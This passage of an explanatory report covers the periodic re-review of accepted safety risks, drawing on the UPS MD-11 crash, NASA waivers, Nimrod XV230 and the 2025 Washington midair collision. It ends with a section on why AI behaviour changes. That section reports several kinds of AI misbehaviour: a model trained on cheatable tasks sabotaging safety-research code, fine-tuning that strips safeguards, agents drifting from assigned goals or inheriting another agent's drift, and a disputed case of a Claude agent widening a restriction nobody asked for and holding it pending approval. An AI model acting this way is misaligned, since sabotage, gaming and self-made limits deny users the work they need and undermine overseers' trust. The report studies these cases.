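According to the NTSB, Boeing told airlines in the 2011 letter about four bearing failures on three aircraft and said that such a failure "would not result in a safety of flight condition". Boeing recommended replacing unserviceable bearings with a new type that had no groove, but it didn't forbid airlines from fitting the old type again. It also added a check to the maintenance manual for mechanics to see whether a race was sticking out beyond the lugs.

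UPS never required that check. In ABC News' *UPS never required inspection of part that failed* (2026), the airline blames Boeing for calling the problem harmless and for never adding the check to the federally approved maintenance schedule. David Springer, who oversees aircraft maintenance at UPS, said the letters made the problem "sound almost benign", according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Years before UPS plane crash, similar flaws were recorded* (2026). UPS has a good point that the letters left out the lug damage, which would have changed their meaning. But Boeing had given UPS a procedure for finding broken races, and the airline could have adopted it without an order.

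Boeing's judgement resembles NASA's "no safety-of-flight issue" label more than an accepted risk. Because Boeing had concluded that there was no danger, nobody had to justify accepting one or set a date to reconsider. The original manufacturer may already have judged otherwise. Jeff Guzzetti, a former crash investigator, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that it had classed failures of this race as a "safety of flight condition" in a 1980 bulletin.

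Boeing then asked to postpone the first detailed inspection of the lugs from 19,900 flights to 29,260. Aviation Week dates the request to 2014, while WTOP News' *NTSB* (2026) gives 2015. Boeing supported the request with a fatigue calculation from the aircraft's original certification, and the FAA agreed after a month's review without asking for more information. If the lugs wore out with b = 3, a value invented for illustration, their failure rate at the first inspection would have been 2.2 times as high under the new limit as under the old one.

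The aircraft that crashed had made 21,043 flights, so under the old limit mechanics would have inspected its lugs before the accident. Whether the inspection would have prevented the crash depends on how much damage they could have detected about 1,100 flights earlier. The old limit was too late for the bearings. AVweb's *A Systems Safety Look at UPS Flight 2976* lists five bearing failures between 2002 and 2009, on aircraft with between 6,058 and 13,650 flights.

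In its defence, the FAA says it had too little information to see a pattern. Airlines and maintenance companies had reported seven of the ten failures to Boeing and four to the FAA, but only two to both. FAA officials testified that four reports spread over years would not have shown a trend. Inconsistent part names also made such reports harder to search, according to AVweb's *NTSB*. Boeing alone sends the FAA about 4,000 safety reports a year, of which only 50 to 100 lead to mandatory orders.

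This is a reasonable defence against the charge of missing a trend, but the officials could have questioned Boeing's assessment of severity without one. A single cracked lug was evidence that a broken bearing could damage the parts that held the engine on. Melanie Violette, an FAA safety adviser, testified that the information about the crack had not reached the formal review, and that the conclusion "might very well have been different" if it had.

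After the accident, UPS inspected its 26 remaining MD-11s and found broken races on three of them, or 12 percent. UPS retired the fleet. FedEx resumed flying its MD-11s in May 2026 under a plan that requires new bearings every 4,000 flights, WTOP News reported. That interval is about two-thirds of the lowest number of flights at which anyone had found a broken race. The real margin is smaller because the races had broken some time before anyone found them.

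### Faults that inspections miss

Inspectors can miss a fault by looking in the wrong place. Mechanics had greased the pylon's bearings 17 days before the crash, but the cracks had started on the inside of the race. From outside, mechanics could see a problem only after the race had split and its halves had slid out of the lugs. Visual inspections therefore couldn't reveal that the race was about to break. At best, they could prevent the lugs from fracturing afterwards, and Boeing had no reason to work out how long that fracture would take because it believed the lugs would hold.

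Proof tests have a similar limit, because they reveal only failures that stop the device from doing what the test requires. An operator who presses a button and watches a shutdown valve close learns that it can close, but not whether it leaks when shut, whether it would close against a full flow of gas, or whether the gas detector would have sent the signal. A more realistic test would cover more of these failures but may be expensive or dangerous, so plants often save it for a planned shutdown. Until then, they should include the untested failures in their calculations, as in the example with 90 percent coverage.

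Design errors are the hardest to find by testing, because a test normally compares a device with its design. If the factory's relief valve is too small for the compressor, it can open at 10 bar as designed and pass every test while the pressure in the tank keeps rising. Adding a second valve with the same wrong spring, or replacing an old valve with another of the same faulty design, repeats the error, much as copies of one AI model share its faults. An engineer has to check the design itself, for example by comparing the valve's capacity with the compressor's output.

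The MD-11's safety analysis wrongly assumed that one lug would hold, and mechanics could have inspected undamaged lugs for years without discovering the error. The bent lug in 2002 and the cracked one in 2007 were reasons to recheck the safety analysis. Boeing no longer has its analysis of the 2002 case, so its representatives could not explain to the NTSB how the company had reached its conclusions.

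## Periodic re-review and other ways to find outdated acceptances

Testing a control does not show whether the other grounds for accepting a risk still hold, so someone has to go back to the original decision and check them.

NASA had a large backlog of waiver reviews by the time it lost Columbia. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board reported that the Shuttle programme's list of critical items had 5,396 entries. Of these, 4,222 were in the most serious class, in which a failure could destroy the spacecraft and kill the crew, and 3,233 of those had waivers. More than 36 percent of the waivers, or over 1,160, had not been reviewed for ten years.

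NASA granted these waivers when it could not redesign or replace a component, so new technology or a larger budget could remove the reason for a waiver. Reviewing the whole list every year would have required reviewing about 13 waivers each working day, and at that pace a signature would have been little evidence of careful review.

Before each mission, NASA's centres and contractors checked that hazard reports were current and technically correct. But no rule required anyone to update a hazard analysis after an anomaly, and many reports justified the risk with phrases such as "based on experience from previous flights this hazard is an 'Accepted Risk'". An engineer could honestly confirm that entry before every launch, because each safe landing added to the experience it cited. A review can find an outdated acceptance only if it considers evidence that could overturn it.

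An *anomaly-triggered review* reopens an acceptance whenever an event contradicts its assumptions, even if the event did no damage. The trigger has to depend on the event, not on how managers classify it. NASA's problem database included only the foam strikes that managers had declared in-flight anomalies, so a strike given a milder label was missing from the records that a later reviewer would search.

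### How many acceptances are outdated at any time

Suppose a plant has 200 acceptances, and each loses one of its premises at a constant rate r of 0.05 a year, which is roughly a 5 percent chance every year. The probability that an acceptance is still sound t years after its last review is e^(−rt), where e is about 2.718. The probability that it is outdated is 1 − e^(−rt). If every review catches and corrects every outdated acceptance, the average over an interval of T years is:

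(1/T) ∫₀ᵀ (1 − e^(−rt)) dt = 1 − (1 − e^(−rT)) / (rT)

This comes to about 5 of the 200 with yearly reviews, 23 with reviews every five years and 43 with reviews every ten years. For short intervals, the formula is close to rT/2. The same approximation applies to a standby device with hidden failures, because an outdated acceptance also stays hidden until someone checks it.

Real reviews miss things. Suppose each review catches a share d of the outdated acceptances, and let x be the share that is outdated just after a review. By the next review, the sound share has fallen from 1 − x to (1 − x)e^(−rT), and the reviewers then miss 1 − d of the rest. In the long run this returns the outdated share to x, which gives:

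1 − x = d / (1 − (1 − d)e^(−rT))

The average outdated share over the interval is then 1 − (1 − x)(1 − e^(−rT))/(rT). For the 200 acceptances:

| Interval | Reviews catch all | Reviews catch 80% | Reviews catch 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 5 | 7 | 14 |
| 5 years | 23 | 32 | 55 |
| 10 years | 43 | 57 | 87 |

A yearly review that catches a third of the outdated acceptances does about as well as a five-yearly review that catches them all. With 400 hours a year, the plant can spend two hours on each acceptance every year or ten hours on each every five years. The longer review is better only if the two-hour review catches less than a third of the outdated acceptances and the ten-hour review catches nearly all of them.

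These figures assume that a later review may catch a lost premise that an earlier one missed. If a tenth of the lost premises are of a kind that the review can never reveal, about 19 of the 200 acceptances will have lost such a premise after 20 years, however often the plant repeats the review. The plant will need a different method to find them.

Triggers between reviews can greatly reduce the number of outdated acceptances. If they immediately reveal half of all lost premises, a ten-yearly review leaves about 23, the same as a five-yearly review without triggers.

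The 5 percent rate is invented, and the premises behind real acceptances often fail together. A budget cut or a new type of fuel could undermine fifty acceptances in one month, and a plant that reviews its acceptances every ten years might then keep relying on all fifty for years. Plants therefore have good reason to review acceptances after any large change as well as on a fixed schedule.

### What the law requires

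Three bodies of law set maximum intervals between safety reviews of installations that could cause a major accident. The European Union (EU) nuclear safety directive has required a reassessment at least every ten years since it was amended in 2014, after the Fukushima accident in Japan. The US workplace safety regulator, OSHA, requires chemical plants to revalidate their *process hazard analyses* (systematic studies of what could go wrong in a chemical process) at least every five years, and the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has a matching rule. The EU's Seveso III directive of 2012 requires sites with large quantities of dangerous substances to review their safety reports at least every five years.

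| Regime | Scope | Reviewer | What can prompt action sooner |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU nuclear, 10 years | The whole installation, including its design basis, ageing, operating experience, new research and newer standards | The operator, under the regulator's control | A special review, such as the European stress tests after Fukushima |
| US chemical, 5 years | The hazard analysis of each covered process, and whether it matches the process as it now runs | A team chosen by the employer, including someone with experience of that process | A planned change to the process, or an incident investigation |
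| EU major hazards, 5 years | The safety report for the whole site | The operator, with examination by the authorities | A major accident at the site, a significant modification, new facts or new technical knowledge |

The nuclear review is the most demanding because it compares an old plant with newer standards. An American revalidation team mainly has to confirm that the analysis still describes the process, so a relief system that was adequate in 1990 could pass even if engineers would build a better one today.

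Seveso III explicitly includes near misses among the sources of knowledge that can justify an early review. American plants must investigate incidents that could have led to a catastrophic release, but an investigation does not automatically reopen the hazard analysis. This gap resembles the one at NASA, although a careful plant can choose to reopen the analysis anyway.

America's nuclear regulator relies on continuous oversight and licence renewals instead of requiring ten-yearly reviews. This can work if the oversight catches problems as they appear, but there is no set date on which someone has to look at the whole plant afresh.

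In all three regimes the operator reviews its own work. The EPA tried to change this for some chemical plants with a 2024 rule that required third-party audits in some circumstances, starting in May 2027 (Mondaq, *RMP Rulemaking Redux*). On 24 February 2026 the agency proposed to undo much of that rule. It would either drop the audit requirement or limit it to plants with two reportable accidents in five years and end it after ten years, according to National Law Review's *EPA Proposes to Revise RMP Regulations (Again)* (2026). In August, the law firm Spencer Fane expected a final rule later in the year (*EPA Proposes Significant Revisions to Risk Management Program Regulations*, 2026).

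The proposal would also remove the explicit requirement to consider natural hazards in a process hazard analysis. A plant could still consider them, but a team that covers only the required items might never check whether the flood level assumed in 1995 is still right.

The EPA supports the proposal by pointing out that reportable accidents fell from 147 in 2014 to 81 in 2023, according to Holland & Knight's *EPA's Proposed Rule Signals Rollback Of Chemical Safety Requirements*. This 45 percent fall came before the new requirements took effect, which is a fair reason to doubt that they are urgent. It doesn't show how many plants were running on outdated analyses, since most outdated analyses cause no accident in a given year. Cost is a weaker argument for the audits. EPA's *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2026) estimates total annual savings of about $235 million to $240 million,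 of which the audits account for $1.9 million to $7.5 million, or roughly 3 percent at most.

### Nimrod XV230: a new safety case that missed the danger

On 2 September 2006 a British reconnaissance aircraft, Nimrod XV230, caught fire in flight over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. The government commissioned the barrister Charles Haddon-Cave to investigate. *The Nimrod Review* (Haddon-Cave, 2009) examined a safety case that was only about 18 months old at the time of the fire. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, and a Ministry of Defence team had written it, with the defence technology company QinetiQ as independent adviser. The safety case took almost four years to produce and cost more than £400,000, according to an extract in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*.

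The fire on RAF Nimrod XV230 probably started when fuel touched a hot pipe. *The folly of 'paper safety'*, a summary by the consultancy Risktec, reports that design flaws from 1969, 1979 and 1989 all played a crucial part, and that earlier incidents should have served as a warning. The safety case was a chance to find all three flaws together, but Haddon-Cave called it "a lamentable job from start to finish" (quoted in Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*).

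The people preparing the Nimrod safety case widely assumed that the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. But when the safety case was finished, aircraft with all three flaws had existed for at most 16 of those years.

The assumption also made the work seem pointless. People who think they already know the answer treat the safety case as paperwork and have little reason to chase missing evidence. BAE Systems left 40 percent of the hazards "Open" and 30 percent "Unclassified", according to the extracts in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*. An open hazard is a useful finding if someone then investigates it, but the project treated the work as finished even though the open hazards showed that the argument for safety was incomplete.

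Haddon-Cave concluded that a competent safety case would have identified the fire risk and prevented the accident. He knew by then which hazard had mattered, while the original analysts had to assess every hazard on the aircraft. But a fuel leak near a hot pipe is not an obscure danger, and the earlier incidents had pointed to it. In a later speech, *Zen and Safety Cases*, Haddon-Cave (2017) described seven factors that had combined over three decades, so a competent safety case would not have had to find them all to prevent the accident.

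### Washington, January 2025: warnings without a decision

On 29 January 2025 an Army helicopter and an American Airlines regional jet collided near Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport, killing all 67 people on board. The helicopter was following Route 4 along the Potomac River, which passes under the path of aircraft landing on runway 33. A helicopter flying over the eastern shoreline at the route's maximum altitude of 200 feet would pass only about 75 feet below a landing aircraft.

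The FAA's own order required a yearly review of helicopter route charts, but the agency could not produce any record of those reviews for the Washington chart. It did have a great deal of data. The NTSB's chairwoman, Homendy (2026), in *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*, gave Congress these figures:

| Source | Period | What it contained |
|---|---|---|
| Pilots' voluntary reports | February 2020 to October 2024 | 85 reports of close calls between helicopters and aeroplanes |
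| Automated proximity data | October 2021 to December 2024 | About 390 encounters a month within one nautical mile and 400 feet vertically |
| Flight tracks on Routes 1 and 4 | January 2018 to February 2025 | 5.6 encounters a month within 500 feet |
| Cockpit collision alarms | April 2023 to March 2025 | About 15 a month within ten nautical miles |
| Flight tracks on the northern part of Route 4 | January 2024 to January 2025 | 260 of 523 helicopter flights above the altitude limit |

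The 390 encounters a month add up to 15,214, compared with 944,179 commercial operations (Michigan Public, 2025). That is one encounter for every 62 operations. In 85 of the encounters, the aircraft were less than 1,500 feet apart horizontally and less than 200 feet apart vertically.

Some of this evidence emerged only after the accident, when investigators analysed aircraft tracks that the FAA had never used to look for close encounters or altitude violations. But an automated FAA system also generated 874 reports of potentially risky events around the airport between June 2022 and May 2025. FAA reviewers mostly checked whether anyone had broken a rule, and they classed none of the events as a near midair collision. At Washington, controllers routinely let helicopter pilots keep clear of other aircraft by eye, so two aircraft could pass dangerously close without breaking a rule.

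The FAA could have seen that this crossing was dangerous without comparing it with other airports. Homendy acknowledges that the lack of a common measure makes airports hard to compare. The FAA had no standard definition of "too close", so nobody could easily tell whether 390 encounters a month was unusual for a busy airport. But a military helicopter and a regional jet had nearly collided in the same area in 2013. A working group of the airport's controllers then proposed moving or eliminating that section of Route 4, and repeated the proposal in later years. Members of the group recalled getting no explanation of why senior managers did not adopt it. The FAA also refused to mark collision "hotspots" on the helicopter chart, because it reserved that term for hazards on the ground.

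The NTSB's *Midair Collision PSA Airlines Bombardier CRJ700 Airplane and Sikorsky UH-60 Military Helicopter* includes the position of the helicopter route, the lack of regular reviews and the failure to act on recommendations in the probable cause. The NTSB also blamed the helicopter crew's failure to keep clear of the jet, the high workload in the control tower and the Army's failure to warn pilots about errors in their altimeters. A yearly review could have led to the route being moved, though it would not have removed all these causes.

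### What each method finds and misses

The Washington evidence came from several sources, none of which would have revealed the whole problem alone. The table compares six ways to check whether an acceptance still holds.

| Method | Finds | Misses |
|---|---|---|
| Document review | Lapsed dates, missing signatures, reasons that later documents contradict | Differences between the documents and the plant |
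| Site audit | Wrong settings, blocked equipment, work that departs from the procedure | Rare conditions, and faulty rules that everyone follows correctly |
| Trend analysis | Slow changes, and clusters of similar events | Hazards that leave no data, and events that people left out of the data |
| Incident reporting | Surprises that nobody had thought to measure | Events that people don't notice or don't report |
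| Unannounced drill | Whether people and equipment respond in time on an ordinary day | Emergencies too dangerous to stage, and decline since the last drill |
| Independent re-analysis | Wrong assumptions and faulty calculations | Facts that nobody has collected, and errors that both analysts share |

The Army helicopter illustrates the case for site audits. Its transponder was supposed to broadcast its position to other aircraft, but there is no sign that it had done so since it was installed in April 2023. The check after installation should have revealed this, and the Army had no recurring check. Inspectors later found wrong settings on several other helicopters in the same battalion. A review of installation paperwork would have missed the fault on all of these helicopters. The fault did not contribute to the collision, because radar was tracking the helicopter and the jet couldn't have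 received the broadcast.

Incident reporting depends heavily on who is willing to report. Between January 2011 and August 2023, people filed 520 reports about the airport through a voluntary programme for air traffic staff. The Army brigade's pilots flew in the same airspace but had filed no report of a near collision there, and no hazard reports of any kind in the year before the accident. A manager who read only the Army's records could have concluded that the route was safe. When a busy operation files no reports, someone should ask its pilots why.

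Drills are useful where a control depends on a quick human response. An alert sounded in the Washington tower about 20 seconds before the collision. In research cited by Homendy, expert tower controllers' average time to detect an abnormal event ranged from 14 to 204 seconds. An unannounced drill in a simulator could have shown, without endangering anyone, that such a late alert might leave no time to act.

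Independent re-analysis could have found the flaw in Route 4 without any incident data. The permitted errors in a helicopter's altimeter system can add up to more than 100 feet, and Army standards allow pilots to stray by another 100 feet. Either amount is larger than the 75-foot gap. The collision happened at about 278 feet, and the crew probably saw an altitude about 100 feet too low. Comparing the route design with the altimeter specification could have shown that staying below 200 feet on the dial did not ensure separation. Three of the battalion's pilots told investigators they had assumed that staying below 200 feet would keep them separated.

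An organisation should therefore choose how to check a premise by asking how that premise would fail. Rereading the file every year is a poor check on an acceptance that relies on an operator's reaction. If an acceptance relies on a calculation, many drills can succeed without revealing an error in it, because they may all take place under conditions where the error makes no difference.

### Independence and the pull of the earlier decision

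Reviewers who depend on the people they review have reasons to agree with them. Government auditors pointed out in 1990 that NASA's safety offices got most of their money from the programmes they oversaw, and this was still true when NASA lost Columbia. One official at the Johnson Space Center represented the centre, the Shuttle programme and headquarters at different points in the safety process. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board observed that he had to give an independent assessment of his own activities.

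Apart from the problem of money, safety staff in committee meetings usually had less information and poorer means of analysis than the engineers. During Columbia's last flight, safety representatives attended the meetings about the foam strike but were passive, according to the findings compiled by Spaceflight Now. An independent reviewer therefore needs enough time and expertise to redo the analysis. The Nimrod safety case project finished with hazards still open even though it had an independent adviser.

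As a better model, the Board cited the Aerospace Corporation, a non-profit that independently checks US Air Force launches. Its staff review the design, hardware and software and then formally verify that a rocket is ready. The Board reports a failure rate of 2.9 percent for these launches, against 14.6 percent in the commercial sector. The difference is encouraging but far from conclusive, because the Air Force may also have bought more proven rockets or spent more on each launch.

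Even an independent reviewer can be influenced by the previous answer through *anchoring*, the tendency to keep an estimate close to a number or judgement one has already seen. A reviewer who opens a file marked "improbable" starts by looking for a reason to change that rating, and may find none if the file was written to defend the decision. In 1988 a committee that examined NASA's waivers found that the reasons for keeping critical items "appear biased toward proving that the design is 'safe'" and sometimes took no account of significant contrary evidence.

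Two reviewers who would each catch half of the outdated acceptances would together catch 75 percent if they worked independently. If the second reviewer adopted the first's conclusion without checking it in eight cases out of ten, they would together catch only 55 percent, at nearly the same cost.

A plant can reduce anchoring by first giving the reviewer a description of the hazard, the current test results and the incident reports. She writes down her own estimates of severity and likelihood and her own conditions for accepting the risk before she opens the old record. Both sides should then explain any large difference. An outside reviewer will sometimes disagree because she has misunderstood the plant, so the old record should remain part of the review. This process takes longer than confirming an existing entry, but the extra time is probably worth it for hazards that could kill someone.

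### From finding to repair

A review achieves nothing until someone acts on its findings. Suppose the plant reviews its 200 acceptances every year and catches every outdated one, but takes two years to correct each. On average, an acceptance is then sound for 20 years, outdated but undetected for about six months, and known to be outdated for two years. At any time, about 4 of the 200 are outdated but undetected, and about 18 are waiting to be corrected. Reviewing twice as often would reduce the number of outdated acceptances by about 2, while halving the correction time would reduce it by about 8.

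Safety improvements are often delayed for lack of money. NASA presented a programme of Shuttle safety upgrades to Congress in 2000 and then cancelled or deferred nearly all of them. A system for spacing out arriving aircraft had been in place for at least ten years, and controllers in the Washington area had trained on it, but the FAA had never activated it. In February 2025 the project was on hold for lack of money. Such decisions can be reasonable, since no organisation can pay for every improvement. But if an organisation accepted a risk partly because it planned a repair, it needs to review that acceptance when it postpones the repair.

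Other findings go unaddressed because nobody is required to respond to them. In 2023 the facility that directs traffic towards the airport asked for a lower arrival rate. Its manager said the request was not escalated because it was "too political". A simple remedy is to give every safety recommendation a named owner and a deadline, and to require either action or a written refusal with reasons. The EPA's 2024 rule required documentation of declined recommendations, but the agency now proposes to change that requirement.

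An organisation can often restrict an activity while a permanent repair is pending. In March 2025 the NTSB urgently recommended closing the dangerous section of Route 4 whenever runway 33 was in use for landings or runway 15, the same strip in the other direction, for departures. Three days later the FAA removed the section from its charts. Helicopter operators lost a useful route, and the FAA had to look for another. But runway 33 was used infrequently, so the NTSB's narrower restriction would have caused relatively little disruption at any time after the near collision in 2013.

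## How AI systems change behaviour, and why this is not wear

Each flight rubbed a little metal off Alaska Airlines' jackscrew nuts, but answering questions does not wear down a large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Such a model consists mainly of *weights*, billions of numbers that its developer sets during training. A computer uses the weights to calculate each answer but does not change them. An engineer can confirm this with a checksum, a short code that will almost certainly differ if even one digit in the file that stores the weights has changed.

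People who use an AI system for months still often report that it has changed, and sometimes they are right. The weights are only one of the things that determine an answer. Another is the user's input. A third is the *context*, meaning everything the model processes along with the input, such as the developer's standing instructions, the earlier conversation and the results from any tools. The last is the serving system, the software and chips that do the calculation. Most systems also pick at random among the likelier ways to continue a text, so a system's behaviour is really a set of probabilities:

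P(answer | input, context, weights, serving system)

If the probabilities for a given input change while the weights stay the same, the context or the serving system must have changed. Randomness in the output makes such changes hard to notice. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) point out in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, written for the US standards institute NIST, that the same input can produce subtly or even vastly different behaviour. One odd answer is therefore weak evidence that anything has changed.

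### Different inputs and different right answers

Suppose the factory uses a model to sort maintenance reports into urgent and routine. It sorts 95 percent of typed reports correctly, but only 70 percent of handwritten ones. At first one report in ten is handwritten, so its overall accuracy is 0.9 × 95 + 0.1 × 70, or 92.5 percent. Then the factory hires contractors who write by hand, and the handwritten share rises to 60 percent. Accuracy falls to 0.4 × 95 + 0.6 × 70, or 80 percent, although nobody has changed the model.

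This is *data drift*, a change in the mix of inputs, P(input), while the right answer to each input stays the same. *Concept drift* is a change in the right answers, P(right answer | input). It would occur if the factory started to store a flammable gas in its tank. Reports of small leaks, which used to be routine, would then be urgent. If 8 percent of reports describe small leaks, and the model correctly marked them all as routine before, its accuracy would drop from 92.5 to 84.5 percent on the day the gas arrives, even though it would give the same answers as the day before.

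Neither kind is behavioural drift in the strict sense, because the model still does the same thing in comparable situations. The model nevertheless gives more wrong answers, and restoring an earlier version would not help because that version has the same weakness. The factory would have to retrain the model, change its instructions or stop using it for those reports.

Users can cause data drift by adapting to the system. If fitters learn that any report containing the word "pressure" gets attention within the hour, they will start using the word in reports about broken lamps. They may also adapt without changing the inputs. A supervisor who has checked 200 sorted reports without finding an error will probably stop checking, and the next error will then reach the workshop. The control around the model has drifted, even though the model itself is no worse. Rao and colleagues list feedback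 loops between people and AI among the things that are hard to monitor.

### New versions and further training

Developers often replace a model's weights without renaming the product. In 2023 Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou compared the March and June versions of GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. They first reported that its accuracy in judging whether numbers were prime had fallen from 97.6 percent to 2.4 percent. Many readers took this as proof that GPT-4 was getting stupider.

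The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor then pointed out that every number in the test was prime. The March version called nearly every number prime and the June version called nearly every number composite, so neither was doing much to check. On a test with equal numbers of primes and composites, both versions would have scored about 50 percent. The study had found a large change in behaviour, which is different from a loss of ability. Such a change can still matter. The June version also tended to wrap computer code in formatting marks, which would break any program that ran the output directly, even if the code was correct.

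A new version of a model can be better at some things and worse at others. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reported an example in its documentation for Mythos 5.2. According to the Russian technology site iXBT (*Anthropic отрицает, что обучала Claude саботажу пользователей*, 2026), Mythos 5.2 left feasible programming work unfinished in 6 to 13 percent of medium and hard sessions, compared with 4 percent for the earlier Fable 5.1. Later tests suggested that different instructions could reduce these early stops, so the model's weights were only part of the cause.

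Some habits build up over several versions. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces an increase in goblins and gremlins in its models' metaphors. Use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175 percent after the launch of GPT-5.1. By GPT-5.4, the optional "Nerdy" personality produced 2.5 percent of responses but 66.7 percent of "goblin" mentions. Its rate of mentions per response was about 78 times that of the rest of ChatGPT.

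The habit came from reinforcement learning, a form of training that scores some answers higher than others. In 76.2 percent of the datasets OpenAI checked, the score meant to encourage the Nerdy style also tended to be higher for answers that mentioned these creatures. The habit then spread to answers without the Nerdy setting. OpenAI thinks it spread further when the company used model-written answers as training examples. GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy setting, but its training had begun before anyone found the cause, and the rate at which it mentioned goblins rose again.

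Mentions of goblins are harmless and unusually easy to count. The same process could presumably spread a habit such as excessive agreement with users, which a word search would not reveal. This is OpenAI's account of its own training, but it is fairly convincing because the company checked the scores directly and tracked the habit through training with and without the Nerdy instructions.

Further training can also remove safety behaviour. In 2023 Xiangyu Qi and colleagues showed that training GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples, for less than $0.20, undid many of its safeguards. Training on harmless data also weakened the safeguards of the models they tested, but less. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with hidden security flaws. The model then gave harmful answers about 20 percent of the time to selected questions unrelated to code, so it had apparently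 learned something broader than how to write insecure code. The effect disappeared when the examples were changed only so that the user asked for insecure code for a class.

MPost's *Anthropic Study Reveals Claude AI Developing Deceptive Behaviors Without Explicit Training* (2025) describes a similar effect. Researchers gave a model documents about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it on tasks where cheating was possible. As soon as the model learned to cheat, other misbehaviour increased. In a test that placed it in a safety research project, it sabotaged the code in 12 percent of trials. The researchers had chosen tasks that were easy to cheat on, so this figure is weak evidence of how often ordinary training has such effects. But the result shows that a developer can't assume that training on one task leaves the rest of the model's behaviour unchanged. A safety case for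 the original model therefore does not cover a version that a customer has trained further.

### Prompts, tools and serving software

Behaviour can change just as much when the weights stay fixed. In March and April 2026, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, complained that it had got worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* attributed the complaints to three separate changes:

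| Change | Introduced | Reversed or fixed | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower default for how long the model reasons before answering | 4 March | 7 April | Faster but less capable answers |
| Deletion of old reasoning from sessions left idle for an hour | 26 March | 10 April | A fault repeated the deletion at every turn, so the model seemed forgetful |
| An instruction to keep text short | 16 April | 20 April | A 3 percent drop on one evaluation |

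Customers who used the same models directly, without Claude Code or two related products, were not affected, which is good evidence that the fault was in the products built around the models. Each change also had a sensible purpose. The first change reduced long delays that made the program seem frozen, and the second was meant to save users money. The instruction about length had passed several weeks of internal tests.

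Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes an earlier episode involving its servers, in which three faults overlapped in August and September 2025. The first fault sent some requests for the Claude Sonnet 4 model, initially about 0.8 percent, to servers set up for much longer texts. On 29 August engineers made a routine change to how they spread work across servers, and in the worst hour, two days later, the share reached 16 percent.

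The damage was uneven because the routing was "sticky", so a user whose request went to the wrong server was likely to be sent back there. Suppose 0.8 percent of requests go to the wrong server and each user sends 50. If each request is routed independently, about a third of users get at least one bad answer. If the routing is perfectly sticky, 0.8 percent of users get 50 bad answers each and everyone else gets none. The average number of bad answers per user is the same, but in the second case a few users will be certain the system is broken while their colleagues see nothing wrong.

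The second fault occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions. The third came from removing a safeguard whose full role nobody had understood. In December 2024 engineers had added a workaround because the system sometimes dropped the most probable next word. They removed it in August 2025, believing they had fixed the underlying problem. But the workaround had also been hiding a deeper fault in a shortcut for finding the most probable words. Without the workaround, the shortcut could return completely wrong results. Whether the fault appeared depended on unrelated operations, so the system could answer a question correctly once and fail on the same question the next time.

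Companies can also make such changes deliberately and in secret. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026, it planned to reduce the quality of answers to some requests about building advanced AI models without telling the user. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reported that the company had disclosed the plan on page 13 of a long technical document. The methods included rewriting the user's request and adjusting the model's internal calculations. Anthropic estimated that they affected about 0.03 percent of traffic, and dropped the practice within two days after an outcry. Users who got a poor answer in those two days could not tell whether the model couldn't do better or the company had intervened.

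### Long conversations and agents' notes

Accumulated context is the cause that looks most like wear, because the system changes as people use it. The model processes the earlier conversation along with each new question, and as this text grows, it can pull the model's behaviour away from the original instructions. According to *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026), researchers in 2024 found significant changes in the personality of Meta's LLaMA-2-70B within eight rounds of conversation with a copy of itself.

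The subject of a conversation affects how much a model changes during it. In *The Assistant Axis* (2026), Lu and colleagues had GPT-5 play the user in 100 conversations on each type of subject with a smaller model, Qwen 3 32B. They measured how far the smaller model's internal activity moved from the pattern typical of a helpful assistant. It moved only slightly during coding and writing, but much further when the user discussed emotional problems or the nature of AI. A developer who tested long conversations only about code would have missed most of this movement.

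An *agent* is an AI system that carries out a task in many steps, often with tools. In *Technical Report* (2025), Arike and colleagues found that every agent they tested tended to drift from its assigned goal when it had to adapt over a long task and other information pushed it towards a competing goal. They attributed part of this drift to pattern-matching, in which an agent repeats what it has recently done.

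In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with newer models. Each agent managed a fictional investment fund with instructions to maximise profit, while messages in the simulation urged it to reduce emissions instead. If an agent invests its whole budget, its drift score is the share of that money in stocks that conflict with its goal, so an agent with 30 percent in such stocks scores 0.3.

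The newer agents scored almost zero for drift over 30 steps. But when they took over from an older, weaker agent that had already drifted, several continued in its direction. Some seemed to identify the correct goal and still failed to move the money. Only GPT-5.1 resisted consistently across all versions of the experiment. These results came from ten runs per test in the trading simulation, and even ten perfect runs leave a 95 percent upper bound of 26 percent on the chance of drift. If a company replaces a weak agent halfway through a job and gives the better one its records, the new agent may continue the old one's mistakes, a danger that tests of a single agent would miss.

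An agent's instructions can also lose their effect while a description of them remains in its memory. *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?* (2026) examines a long-running agent whose assigned persona was no longer among the system's highest-priority instructions, though the conversation still described it. An operator who searched the agent's memory would have found the persona and might have assumed nothing was wrong.

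Agents that write rules for themselves can create a similar problem. In November 2026 Jake Kozloski, who runs the dating app Keeper, accused Claude of sabotaging the company's software by removing some users' stated preferences about skin tone. According to Mint's *Anthropic reacts as Claude accused of altering AI matchmaking startup's code*, a timeline based on an engineer's session logs suggested that one Claude agent had widened an existing restriction on 20 October. Two days later Claude recorded that the restriction would stay until the team lead approved a change. Kozloski estimated that about 6.5 percent of members were affected.

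Edwin Arbus of Anthropic denied that the company had trained Claude to sabotage work. He attributed such reports to "overcaution" and acknowledged that Claude could stick too closely to its own rules during long tasks. The Keeper case remains disputed, and Kozloski had not released the logs behind a second accusation. If Arbus is right, the remedy is to have the agent review and delete the rules it set for itself, which is much simpler than retraining the model.

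### How the comparison with wear holds up

| | Wear | Behavioural drift |
|---|---|---|
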